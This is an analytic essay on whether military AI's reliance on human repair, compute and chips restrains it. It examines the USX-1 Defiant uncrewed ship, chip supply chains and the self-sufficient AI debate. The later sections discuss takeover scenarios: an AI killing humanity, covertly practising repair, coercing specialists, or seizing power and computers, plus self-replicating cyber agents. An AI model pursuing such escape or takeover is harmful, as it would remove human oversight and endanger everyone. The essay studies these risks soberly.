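# Repair, computing power and chips: does dependence on people limit the autonomy of military AI?

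## The argument and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Drones with part of this ability already fly in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the US Navy has tested engines for large ships that will sail without a crew. Critics fear that people will lose control of such weapons. One reply is that the machines will still need people, however good their software becomes. Mechanics repair them, technicians run the data centres behind the larger AI models, and factory workers make the chips. On this view, dependence gives people a kind of control, because they can stop doing this work.

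Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, give a short version of the argument. Even if people lost control of an armed robot, they write, it would still depend on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and could do only so much damage before these ran out. They liken a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. The broader version adds computing power and chips to the list of things that can run out. It has four steps:

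1. An autonomous military system needs repair, computing power (compute, for short) and chips.
2. People supply these things.
3. Those people can withhold them.
4. Withholding them would restrain the system soon enough to matter.

The conclusion needs all four steps, and any one of them can be false while the others hold.

### Where the argument can break

Some systems need very little support from people. A drone that crashes into its target, for example, never comes back for repair. Dubber and Lazar themselves raise a larger exception, software agents in computer networks, which can copy themselves and attack without fuel, munitions or maintenance. Most of their paper is a warning about cyberweapons of this kind. The exception is narrower than they make it sound, because software still runs on chips and electricity that somebody supplies. But an agent that had spread across thousands of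 hacked computers would have thousands of unwitting suppliers, and no single one could cut it off.

Machines may also replace people as the suppliers. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that diagnoses faulty machines in Google's data centres. It cut machines' time out of service by 18.3% for GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common chips for AI) and by 16.1% for TPUs (Google's own AI chips). A person or a machine still has to replace the broken part once the fault is found, but the human share of repair work is clearly not fixed.

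The people a military depends on may not be free to refuse their help. A navy mechanic, for example, works under orders. Kate Conroy, a researcher who spoke at a Red Cross conference, argued in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that wealthy militaries control more of the infrastructure and supply chains behind autonomous weapons than poor ones, which have to rely on commercial services, governments or allies. A threat to withhold supplies therefore puts the most pressure on the forces that are already weakest. It also matters who withholds the supplies, because a government that stops selling chips to a rival may weaken the rival's army without giving the rival's citizens any more say over what that army's weapons do.

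Finally, a supplier that is able and willing to refuse may still do so too late, because most systems run for a while on what they already have.

### What "autonomous" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that no definition of a fully autonomous weapon is generally accepted, although writers most often cite the one in a US Department of Defense directive. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study by Boulanin and Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recommends asking which of a machine's functions it performs alone. For example, a missile may steer itself while an officer chooses the target. The argument from dependence involves three abilities that need separate names.

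Autonomy in targeting is the ability to choose and attack a target without an operator, and it comes in degrees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses "last mile" targeting, where software completes the attack of a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost its connection to the operator. The Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine, works similarly. A person selects the target and the drone can do the rest, including the final strike.

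Endurance is how long a system keeps working before it needs fuel, parts or repair from outside. The U.S. Navy (2024) announced in December that the last in a series of engine systems for crewless ships had run for 720 hours without a break. The Navy's test rules allowed no human intervention or maintenance, and an engine passed only if it showed no fault that would have needed attention during 30 days at sea. An unarmed cargo ship could use the same engine, since endurance is a matter of engineering and has little to do with targets.

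Self-sufficiency is the ability of a whole force to maintain and replace itself without human labour, and no army is close to this. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for the same idea applied to AI and machines in general. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, one of which is the ability to keep going after the people who supported it were gone.

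A weapon can have autonomy in targeting and neither of the other abilities. The clearest example is loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that some of them could already find and attack targets alone, within an area and a period that people had set beforehand. Such a weapon flies once and factory workers have to build the next one, but those workers do not choose the target. A weapon's dependence on human labour therefore does not prove that a human decided whom it would attack, and much of the public worry about these weapons concerns that decision.

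The abilities also apply at different levels. Targeting is an ability of a single weapon. Endurance can describe a weapon or a fleet, and a fleet can outlast every machine in it if replacements keep coming. Self-sufficiency can only describe an entire armed force together with its workshops, mines and factories. Sustainment is the military term for everything that keeps equipment working, including the people.

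### Compute, chips and stability

Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and inference is the computation that runs it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models are about one terabyte and fit on a portable disk. A country that loses access to new chips may therefore be unable to train its next model but have no trouble running the one it has.

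Inference can happen in a data centre or on board the weapon. Onboard computing means running a model on a small computer inside the machine, with no link to a data centre. Drones in Ukraine often use both, according to Transformer's news explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. A vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, makes split-second judgments such as whether an object is a target, and everything else happens in a data centre. If an enemy cuts the link, such a drone loses the larger models but can still recognise what is in front of it. Transformer reports that the AI company Anthropic objects to drawing a sharp line between onboard and data-centre computing, because armed forces will want to keep their drones connected to the most powerful models whenever they can.

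The production of advanced chips depends on very few companies. The American company Nvidia designs many of the AI accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) used in data centres, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, print the finest circuits. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes them, according to Sterling and Vifflin (2026) in *Chip machine maker ASML booms amid supply crunch*. Mint's *AI's Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check?* reports that this was still true in October 2026, and puts the price of the newest model at around $400 million and the wait for one at more than a year. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished accelerator. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative to TSMC at a comparable scale,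 and judges that nobody can now build a secret factory for such chips because it would be too large and too complex.

This narrow chain is one reason people who want to regulate AI are drawn to compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that outsiders can detect chips, count them and deny someone access to them, all of which is much harder with training data or a model's abilities. It also criticizes existing policies for assuming, without demonstrating, that the technical means to do all this exist.

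A narrow supply chain gives control over the flow of chips still to be delivered, but not over the stock already delivered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, and that the world's stock had tripled within the year. If all sales had stopped on 1 January 2026, the stock would have stopped growing, but its owners would have kept what they had. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at that time. They too could refuse a customer, without waiting for any chips to wear out.

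Strategic stability means that rival powers have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) summarises an older theory behind this idea, that both sides have less incentive to attack when technology helps defenders more than attackers. Dependence on suppliers can strengthen or weaken stability. A country that can keep its drones flying for only a few weeks without its suppliers may hesitate to start a war. But if its drones will last six months after an embargo begins, the embargo gives its leaders a reason to fight at once, while the drones still work.

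### A comparison with invented numbers

Imagine a drone, a ship and a data centre whose suppliers all stop on the same day.

The drone flies for one hour on a charged battery and takes 20 minutes to reach a target. Its army has 10,000 such drones in stock and uses 200 a day, so the stock lasts 50 days.

The ship needs service every 90 days, three times the length of the Navy's engine test, and can fire all its missiles in one day. If it leaves port on the day supplies stop, it has the full 90 days before it needs service. If a fleet's ships are spread evenly over the service cycle, the average ship has 45 days left, and a third of the fleet is due for service within a month.

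The data centre has 10,000 chips, of which 9% fail each year. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) cites the data scientist David Bader for that rate. With no replacements, the number still working after *t* years is 10,000 × 0.91^*t*. That leaves 9,100 after one year, about 6,240 after five, and half the original number after a little more than seven. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, the centre could run 1,250 copies at the start and 780 five years later.

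Bader's rate of nine per cent a year may well be too high. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) analyses nearly seven years of records from Titan, an American supercomputer. Of 19,319 GPUs, 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the host processor and 3,093 through a memory error, or 22% in all. At Bader's rate, 48% would have failed after seven years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Goedecke concedes that newer chips draw more power and may be less reliable. Owners often replace chips early because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but an army that could not buy new ones would keep the old ones running.

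This assumes that the centre still has power and cooling, and that someone or something routes work around the failed chips. Suppose instead that the electricity company is one of the suppliers that stop, and that the centre has backup fuel for two days but is preparing a cyberattack that takes a week.

| Invented system | Keeps working after supplies stop | Time it needs to do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
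| One drone in flight | up to 1 hour | 20 minutes |
| Store of 10,000 drones | 50 days | 20 minutes |
| Ship fresh from service | 90 days | 1 day |
| Data centre with electricity | over 7 years, until half its chips have failed | 1 week |
| Data centre without outside electricity | 2 days | 1 week |

Suppliers can prevent a harm by withholding what a system needs only if they notice the problem and decide to act early enough for the system to stop working before the harm is done. In the table, only the data centre without outside electricity meets this condition, and only if the electricity company acts within five days. In every other case, the first harm occurs before the shortage affects the system.

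The result changes if the war lasts a year. The drones run out in the second month and the ships are idle after the third, while a data centre with electricity loses less than a tenth of its chips over the year. So for drones and ships, a cut in supplies limits how long the harm lasts, even where it cannot prevent it from starting. Dubber and Lazar's comparison with an industrial accident fits the single ship, which runs out of missiles after a day, but fits 50 days of drone attacks rather poorly.

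Whether dependence on people restrains a particular system, then, comes down to four questions, and the answers may differ for one weapon, a fleet and an armed force:

1. What must people supply?
2. How long can the system do without it?
3. Who can withhold it?
4. What happens if they do?

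## A ship built to sail for a year without repair: USX-1 Defiant

USX-1 Defiant is an uncrewed American ship with no bunks, galley, toilets or passageways. It is 180 feet (55 metres) long and displaces about 240 metric tons. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops experimental technology for the US military, commissioned it under its No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme. The contractor Serco designed it, and a yard in Washington State completed it in February 2025. The aim, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, is a vessel that can operate at sea for up to a year without human intervention. Defiant is a difficult case for the argument that dependence on people limits the autonomy of military AI, because its designers set out to reduce that dependence.

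Defiant is so far a test of endurance, not an autonomous weapon system. Ryan Maatta, who manages marine engineering at Serco, said in TWZ's *Defiant Drone Ship Gets Closer To Months-Long DARPA At Sea Demonstration* (2025) that DARPA's trials would include no mission equipment, and that firing a weapon would always need a person in the loop. But Serco has displayed a model with a missile launcher on the bow, and Maatta suggested that such ships could carry extra missiles for destroyers.

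### Taking the mechanics off the ship

On an ordinary warship, the sailors do much of the maintenance and repair. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed the executive officers of Navy ships, and 75% said it was at least moderately difficult for sailors to complete repairs with the classroom training available. But the sailors are there when a pump stops. A large drone aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper has no mechanic on board, but it lands after each flight and a ground crew can work on it. An uncrewed ship in the middle of the Pacific has to cope with a fault until it reaches a port.

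Defiant's designers dealt with this mainly by adding spare capacity. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) calls the approach "graceful degradation". Machines may fail during the year, as long as enough still work at the end for the ship to meet its full requirements at 15 knots or more (its top speed is about 20). The design spreads power generation among several units, adds large batteries, and drives the ship with propulsors in separate pods. The Navy's research office has since picked Defiant as a candidate for testing a new power system of four 200-kilowatt generators, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026). Hyliion, which makes the generators, presents them as suited to a vessel that nobody can service at sea.

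Spare machines are useful only if something detects a fault and switches over in time. Gregory Avicola, who managed the programme at DARPA, described the software for this in SIGNAL Media's *DARPA Lays Course for Unmanned Maritime Future* as a kind of chief engineer. It reads temperature, flow, voltage and current sensors throughout the ship, then reroutes power or fluids around failing equipment. Because Serco was designing the ship from scratch, its engineers could put a sensor wherever the software needed one. Avicola told Ewing, in *New Officers in Charge*, that if a rudder starts to respond poorly, the engineering software works out how the ship now handles and passes this to the steering software, which adjusts its manoeuvres. The rudder remains faulty, and nothing on board can replace a worn part. Whether robots will ever do such work is disputed.

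Repairs therefore happen in port, and DARPA wanted them to be quick and routine. The main components are modules that yacht yards around the world have the equipment to handle. Maatta said that more than 35 small shipyards in the United States could build the whole ship, and that three manufacturers make engines of the size it uses by the tens of thousands.

Refuelling at sea was a further problem, since sailors on both ships normally handle the lines and hoses. DARPA's method still needs a crew on the tanker to pass across a line and then a fuelling probe, but the probe connects to Defiant with nobody aboard. DARPA and Serco first tried this between two other crewless vessels, Ranger and Mariner, in 2024. They repeated it with Defiant in September 2025, pumping water instead of fuel.

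Defiant may need refuelling quite often. The trade website Naval Technology gives its range as 7,000 nautical miles. On its first ocean passage the ship averaged about 220 miles a day, and if the range figure holds at that speed, a full tank would last 32 days. A year of steady sailing would take eleven refuellings. A ship that mostly holds its position would burn less, but on any long voyage it would run out of fuel well before the end of the year. DARPA knew this was a weakness of crewless ships in general. In a sister programme, Sea Train, it tried to roughly triple their range by having them sail in a connected line or in each other's wake, partly so that they would not always have to stay near a crewed tanker.

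### What the ship has done so far

Defiant reached the Pacific on 4 September 2025. By the dates in DARPA's log, it arrived at Port Hueneme, California, four days later, though the log lists the passage as more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. It spent about a week there refuelling, making fast turns and docking under its own control. By 17 September it was at sea again, and it reached Long Beach at the end of the month after another 1,000 miles. Engineers then spent the winter changing the ship to make it more reliable. It was back on the water in February 2026, and in late March it was in final acceptance trials of new software for navigation and machinery control.

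Going by those dates, Defiant could have stayed at sea without a stop for at most about two weeks in 2025. The 2026 log includes trials off Long Beach but no long voyage, and in May Marine Technology News still described the ship as undergoing sea trials.

In November 2026 Arc, a boat company, announced that it would supply Defiant's power management and electrical systems. Its press release, Seapower's *Arc to Power DARPA's No Manning Required Ship Program* (2026), describes a direct-current system that can diagnose and clear faults by itself and lets someone ashore start the high-voltage equipment, which once required a technician on site. It also says the ship can remain at sea unmanned "for up to 90 days".

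Ninety days is a quarter of the original goal, and it is unclear whether DARPA has lowered that goal. DARPA's *NOMARS USX-1 Defiant By the numbers* (2026), a caption published in January, still gives a year. In 2022 DARPA planned to build a ship that could last a year but to demonstrate it for three months, so Arc may have quoted the length of the demonstration. Either way, 90 days is what the ship is meant to do, not the result of a finished endurance trial, since Arc is still developing the vessel's "electrical backbone".

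The handover to the Navy also seems to be late. The Navy planned to take over Defiant from DARPA in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). That year ended on 30 September, but in late November Arc was still preparing to advise DARPA on putting the systems together.

Other tests also fall well short of a year. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that a smaller Navy vessel, the T38 Devil Ray, ran for 192 hours off California with no people aboard and no escort, and calls these eight days a record. Six engine systems have passed the U.S. Navy's 30-day test, the last of them on land in Utah. In December 2025 Congress required a similar test of the main propulsion and electrical systems, on land or at sea, before the Navy can accept any new medium or large crewless ship. In its budget documents for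 2026, the Navy referred to "weeks-long deployments". The likely customer is therefore asking for about a month, and nobody has yet publicly shown a whole ship running that long at sea.

### The arithmetic of a year without repair

Serco's manager, Maatta, described the target as 90% reliability over a year at sea in Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* (2025), but as 90% availability over the same period to TWZ. Maatta also told TWZ that Serco had met DARPA's requirements. The ship was still in dock trials at the time, so this can only have referred to the design.

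In engineering, reliability is the chance that a ship will go a given period without a disabling failure. Availability is the share of time that it is fit for use. A ship can break down every year and still have 90% availability if repairs are quick. For example, if towing and repair take 30 days, the ship needs to work for only 270 days between breakdowns, which makes it fit for use for 270 of every 300 days.

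Reliability of 90% is far harder. Assume that disabling failures occur at a constant average rate, so that a ship eleven months into its voyage is no more likely to fail tomorrow than one that left port this morning. Assume also that nobody repairs anything on the way. If the mean time between failures is *M* years, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*t*/*M*). Setting this to 0.9 for one year gives

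*M* = 1 / (−ln 0.9) ≈ 9.5 years.

A single diesel engine would therefore have to run for nine and a half years, on average, between disabling failures, which is a long time without a mechanic.

If the ship has two engines, either of which is enough by itself, and they fail independently, it is disabled only if both fail within the year. To keep the chance of that at or below 10%, each engine's chance of failing can be at most √0.1, or about 32%. An engine with the remaining 68% chance of lasting the year has a mean time between failures of 1 / (−ln 0.684), or about 2.6 years, which is almost three quarters less than a ship with a single engine would need.

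The benefit depends heavily on how many of the units the ship really needs:

| Arrangement | Mean time between failures each unit needs, for a 90% chance of a year | The same for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 9.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Two units, either suffices | 2.6 years | 8 months |
| Four units, any three suffice | 6.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Four units, any one suffices | 1.2 years | under 4 months |

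Four generators give a ship three spares if one can carry the whole load, but only one spare if the ship needs three. This explains why DARPA allowed the ship to slow down. A ship that may drop from 20 knots to 15 needs fewer working machines, which leaves more spares.

These figures are for one system, and a ship has many that it cannot do without, including steering, cooling, navigation and communications. If there are ten, each would need a mean time between failures of about 95 years for the ship to have a 90% chance of lasting the year. If every system has a full duplicate, each unit needs a mean time between failures of a little over nine years. The project would be unworkable without duplicates, and even with them the parts have to be very reliable.

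The assumptions are also generous. Two engines are never completely independent, since they may burn the same bad fuel or run on the same faulty software, and a collision can stop both. If there is a 5% chance each year of an event that disables both, each engine must run for an average of 3.8 years before failing, instead of 2.6. If the chance is 10%, no number of spare engines will reach the target. The software that switches between machines could also cause such an event. The size of this risk for Defiant is hard to estimate, but the repeated work on its control software suggests that Serco and DARPA take it seriously.

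Assuming a constant failure rate also leaves out wear. Filters clog and seals harden, so without maintenance, failure is more likely in the twelfth month of a voyage than in the first.

For the same reason, a short test is weak evidence of how a ship will perform on a long voyage. An engine that breaks down once a year on average would pass a 30-day test 92% of the time but would get through a full year only 37% of the time. Even if Defiant completed a year without a disabling failure, that would be only one success, and a ship with a 50% chance of failing could do the same. To show with 90% confidence that such a ship has at least a 90% chance of completing the year without a disabling failure, 22 out of 22 ships would have to do so.

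### The work that waits in port

Justice (2026) argues in *Broken Drone, Far from Home* that small drones may have given people the wrong idea about maintenance, because many have simple electric motors or never return from their first flight. Medium and large uncrewed vessels wear in the same way as crewed warships. Someone has to clean the oil filters, calibrate the sensors, and replace the O-rings, gaskets and sacrificial anodes, which are pieces of metal that corrode so that the hull does not. Barnacles and algae also slow the ship until a crew scrapes them off. Because no one aboard can do this work on station, Justice argues, the vessel has to go to a port, and the mechanics and parts have to get there too.

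Justice illustrates the problem with an imagined crisis in 2028. As a Chinese aircraft carrier puts to sea, an American undersea drone near Indonesia reports an error and has to travel 3,000 miles to Yokosuka in Japan, which takes 15 days. Planners send a crewless surface ship that is overdue for an oil filter change to Singapore, where the specialist technicians need visas and the parts sit in customs for weeks. Justice uses the scenario to support a proposal, and a navy close to war could presumably get a filter through customs faster. The travel times are harder to dismiss. At 15 days in each direction, a vessel would lose 30 days to travel for each repair. It would have to work for 270 days between repairs to reach 90% availability, even if the repair itself took no time.

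According to Justice, the Navy aims to increase its fleet of crewless surface vessels to 39 in 2027 and to have at least 30 in the Indo-Pacific alone by 2030, but it has no framework for repairing them overseas.

GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) found that the $4.3 billion the Navy planned to spend over five years on 21 crewless vessels did not cover operations and sustainment. It also left out the software and data systems that would do the work of a crew, which a senior official expected to cost billions more. The ships would still need people to operate them from shore or from another vessel, and the Navy did not yet know how many.

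GAO also recalled that the Navy had earlier reduced the crews of ordinary ships and relied on automation to make up the difference, a policy called "optimal manning". When the automated systems did not work as planned, maintenance costs rose sharply and the Navy sent more sailors back to the ships. Defiant's designers have the advantage of having planned for a ship without a crew from the start, but they cannot add sailors if the automation doesn't work well enough.

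This evidence is more than four years old. The Navy accepted GAO's recommendation to work out the full cost, but GAO still listed it as open as of September 2024, because the Navy did not plan to complete the estimates until the programmes reached a formal stage of acquisition, possibly several years later. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is mainly about management, attributes slow progress to turnover among senior leaders and shifting priorities. These changes also make it difficult to plan repairs for ships that may never enter service. The Navy merged its medium and large crewless ships into one programme in 2025, then dropped that programme in favour of a marketplace of medium-sized vessels, as reported in Defense Daily's *Navy Changes MUSV Plans Again, Cancelling MASC*.

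A more recent sign of the gap is a Navy request to industry, quoted in Defense Daily's *Navy Seeks Vendor-Neutral USV Maintenance Framework*. The Navy says it is buying several new types of crewless vessel with a life of about five years, but its units lack a good tool for organising the training and maintenance they need to run them independently. Five years is a short life for a ship, and a vessel with the 90% reliability that Serco's manager described would have a 59% chance of reaching retirement without a disabling failure. Either the Navy expects much lower reliability from its new vessels, or it expects the technology to go out of date long before the machinery wears out.

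### Delay or veto

Defiant clearly depends on people and will for some time, but it is much less clear that anyone outside the armed forces could use that dependence to stop it.

Most of the people who would support the ship work for the force that owns it. Sailors from a Navy squadron for crewless vessels took part in the trials at Port Hueneme, and the refuelling method copies standard practice so that tanker crews of the Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's supply ships, can learn it easily. Sailors may occasionally refuse an unlawful order, but they are hardly an independent check on the Navy. The Navy itself can stop a ship by denying it fuel, which could be useful if the communications link failed and the ship kept sailing. But that would be control by the owner, and it would take up to a month to work.

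Contractors have more freedom to refuse. A company has some leverage if it alone understands a ship's software or makes a particular part. The Navy wants a maintenance system that is not tied to any vendor, which suggests that it is aware of this. Defiant's design also reduces contractors' leverage over mechanical repairs. The ship has ordinary commercial engines and many yards could repair it, so a yard that refused the work would mostly lose the business to another.

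Foreign governments could also block repairs. Singapore or Japan, for example, could deny technicians visas or keep a ship out of port. The fleet would shrink gradually. Suppose the 30 ships planned for the Indo-Pacific each work for an average of 270 days between breakdowns. If a repair takes 30 days, about 27 ships are fit for use at any time. If the nearest port closes and each repair takes 90 days, the number falls to 22 or 23. If every port closed and all repairs stopped, half the ships would break down in about six months. They would run out of fuel far sooner without resupply, but an ally that closed its repair yards would not necessarily stop American tankers from sailing.

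None of this would prevent a first attack. According to a press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Navy's next crewless ships were expected to carry a containerised launcher with four missile cells. A ship could empty the launcher on its first day at sea, and would then be of little use as a missile ship until people reloaded it. This limit would matter more for a fleet than for a single ship.

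An enemy has a better chance than any other outsider of cutting off support, because it can sink a tanker or bomb a repair yard. Justice warns that large bases such as Guam and Yokosuka would be vulnerable in a war, and recommends spreading repairs over many smaller ports. If thirty ships depend on two bases, an opponent who fears those ships has a reason to strike the bases early in a crisis. Spreading the work over a dozen ports would weaken that reason, but it would also give each host government less power to restrain the fleet by closing its port.

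## Whether robots can take over repair: the dispute over self-sufficient AI

Defiant still has to return to people for repairs. If robots did that work, the argument from dependence would fail at its second step, because people would no longer supply the repairs. Robots might also take over the larger job of running and renewing data centres, power stations and chip plants. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks it more likely than not that machines will be able to do all of this without people within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance of this within twenty years below 10%.

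Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. If people still ran all the power stations, an AI would not qualify even if it could run them, because it might not get robots to the grid in time after those people died.

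An army needs much less than self-sufficiency to win a war. Suppose robots did all of its repairs for three years using stored spare parts. The army would not be self-sufficient, since people would still have made the parts, but mechanics could not stop it by refusing to work.

### An AI that killed its mechanics

The repair argument is most persuasive against an extreme scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied in an essay, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), that such an AI would destroy what keeps it running. The grid would fail without power plant staff. GPUs last about five to seven years, by the essay's estimate,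 and replacements depend on very few companies. Much of their engineers' knowledge is unwritten, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

AI Impacts accepts that the AI might work out how to do the specialists' jobs, but says it could not be confident of this without practice. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and cannot make a chip. If the AI practised first, people might notice, because it is much easier to see that a machine is running a chip plant than that it is lying about its goals. The AI could also force or persuade the specialists to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in different countries.

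The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts concedes that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. It adds that an AI without such goals has less reason to kill everyone, though some humans kill others and then themselves.

The reply about practice looks the weakest of these. It depends on an AI having to learn these skills in secret, but companies have good commercial reasons to teach them openly. If a manufacturer automates its plant over ten years, everyone can see it happening, and most people may be pleased.

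Readers of the essay raised other difficulties. One suggested that an AI might find a simpler way to make its hardware, or might already have enough automated industry to give it years to learn repair. The same reader expected the easiest route to independence to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. Another worried about a less capable system that seizes computers and power without considering what it depends on. Dependence on people would not deter such a system, because it would not plan far enough ahead to see that nobody would be left to maintain it.

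The essay is also about an AI that kills everyone, but armies do not usually try to kill the people who maintain their own equipment. A military AI could do enormous harm to an enemy population without losing any of those workers. Its need for human repair therefore offers some protection against extinction, but does very little to limit the harm it could do in war.

### A data centre with nobody in it

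How long would the computers last if the mechanics did disappear? If a share *f* of the chips fails each year, (1 − *f*)^*t* of them still work after *t* years. Min and colleagues' figure for the supercomputer Titan, 22% of GPUs lost in nearly seven years, gives

*f* = 1 − 0.78^(1/7) ≈ 3.5% a year.

Titan's annual failure rate of 3.5% may be too low for an abandoned data centre, because its chips were older than today's AI accelerators and drew less power, and people maintained the machine throughout. Bader's rate is 9%. If AI Impacts' lifetime of five to seven years means that half the chips fail within six years, the annual rate is about 11%.

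| Annual failure rate | Chips working after 5 years | After 10 years | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (Titan) | 84% | 70% | almost 20 years |
| 9% (Bader) | 62% | 39% | a little over 7 years |
| 11% (AI Impacts, read as above) | 56% | 31% | 6 years |

These figures overstate the data centre's usable computing power, because a working chip is not always usable. Suppose each server holds eight chips and a large model needs all eight. At Titan's failure rate, the chance that all eight chips in a server still work after five years is 0.965^40, or 24%. At 9% a year, it is 2%. A technician could assemble complete servers using working chips from broken ones. Software can partly compensate by spreading a model over several servers, but the links between servers are usually slower than those inside them.

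Power and cooling would almost certainly fail before the chips did. When one chip out of 10,000 fails, the centre loses a ten-thousandth of its capacity, but a broken pump or transformer can stop a whole hall. If a hall has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each runs for two years on average before it breaks, the chance that both have failed after *t* years without repairs is (1 − e^(−*t*/2))². That chance reaches 50% after about two and a half years and 84% after five. At Titan's failure rate, 84% of the chips would still work after five years, but the cooling would probably have failed.

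The grid might not last even that long. Power stations that burn fuel need deliveries, and storms bring down lines. Lee wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries would avoid some of these problems, but someone would still have to replace the batteries.

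Repair robots that get their instructions from a data centre can depend on the same machines they are meant to repair. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Google DeepMind's newest robot model runs on cloud servers. If such a robot maintained the servers that run it, a single power cut could stop both the servers and the robot. The owner could avoid this by running the robot from a second site or putting a smaller model on board.

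### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably continue for centuries. Lee disagreed on Twitter, and the two then debated the question in an interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

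Their first disagreement is about hands. Lee calls the human hand miraculous because it has so many touch sensors and moves so precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack even the sensors to collect training data on touch. Others reply that a robot doesn't need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars, for example, have cameras that are worse than eyes, but they compensate with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

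Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, a better AI model should make existing robots much more useful, and something like this happened in the autumn of 2026. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The result was very good after five attempts.

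Playground, a company that ranks systems for controlling robots, estimates in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best system's odds of outscoring the same 2024 system doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. Systems had made no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August. Language models took the top two places in the ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

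The absolute results are less impressive. On one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground calculates that the success rate could rise to nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, or to about a quarter at the slower two-year pace. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, so the wide gap between the two figures probably reflects how uncertain the outlook is.

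Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested similar models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, could keep its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, probably the task closest to repair. But in 90 attempts the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

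Factory results are better, partly because the work is more repetitive. Parada (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5 as Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning what a robot sees and hears into movement. In a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz plants, humanoid robots running it handled car parts with 96% success. According to UA.News, a DeepMind director said eliminating the remaining 4% of failures would be difficult.

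That 4% failure rate matters more for repair than for moving parts around. If a repair takes ten steps and each succeeds 96% of the time, the whole repair succeeds about 66% of the time (0.96^10). For a twenty-step repair to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A robot can often retry a failed step, so actual success rates should be higher, unless the first attempt breaks something.

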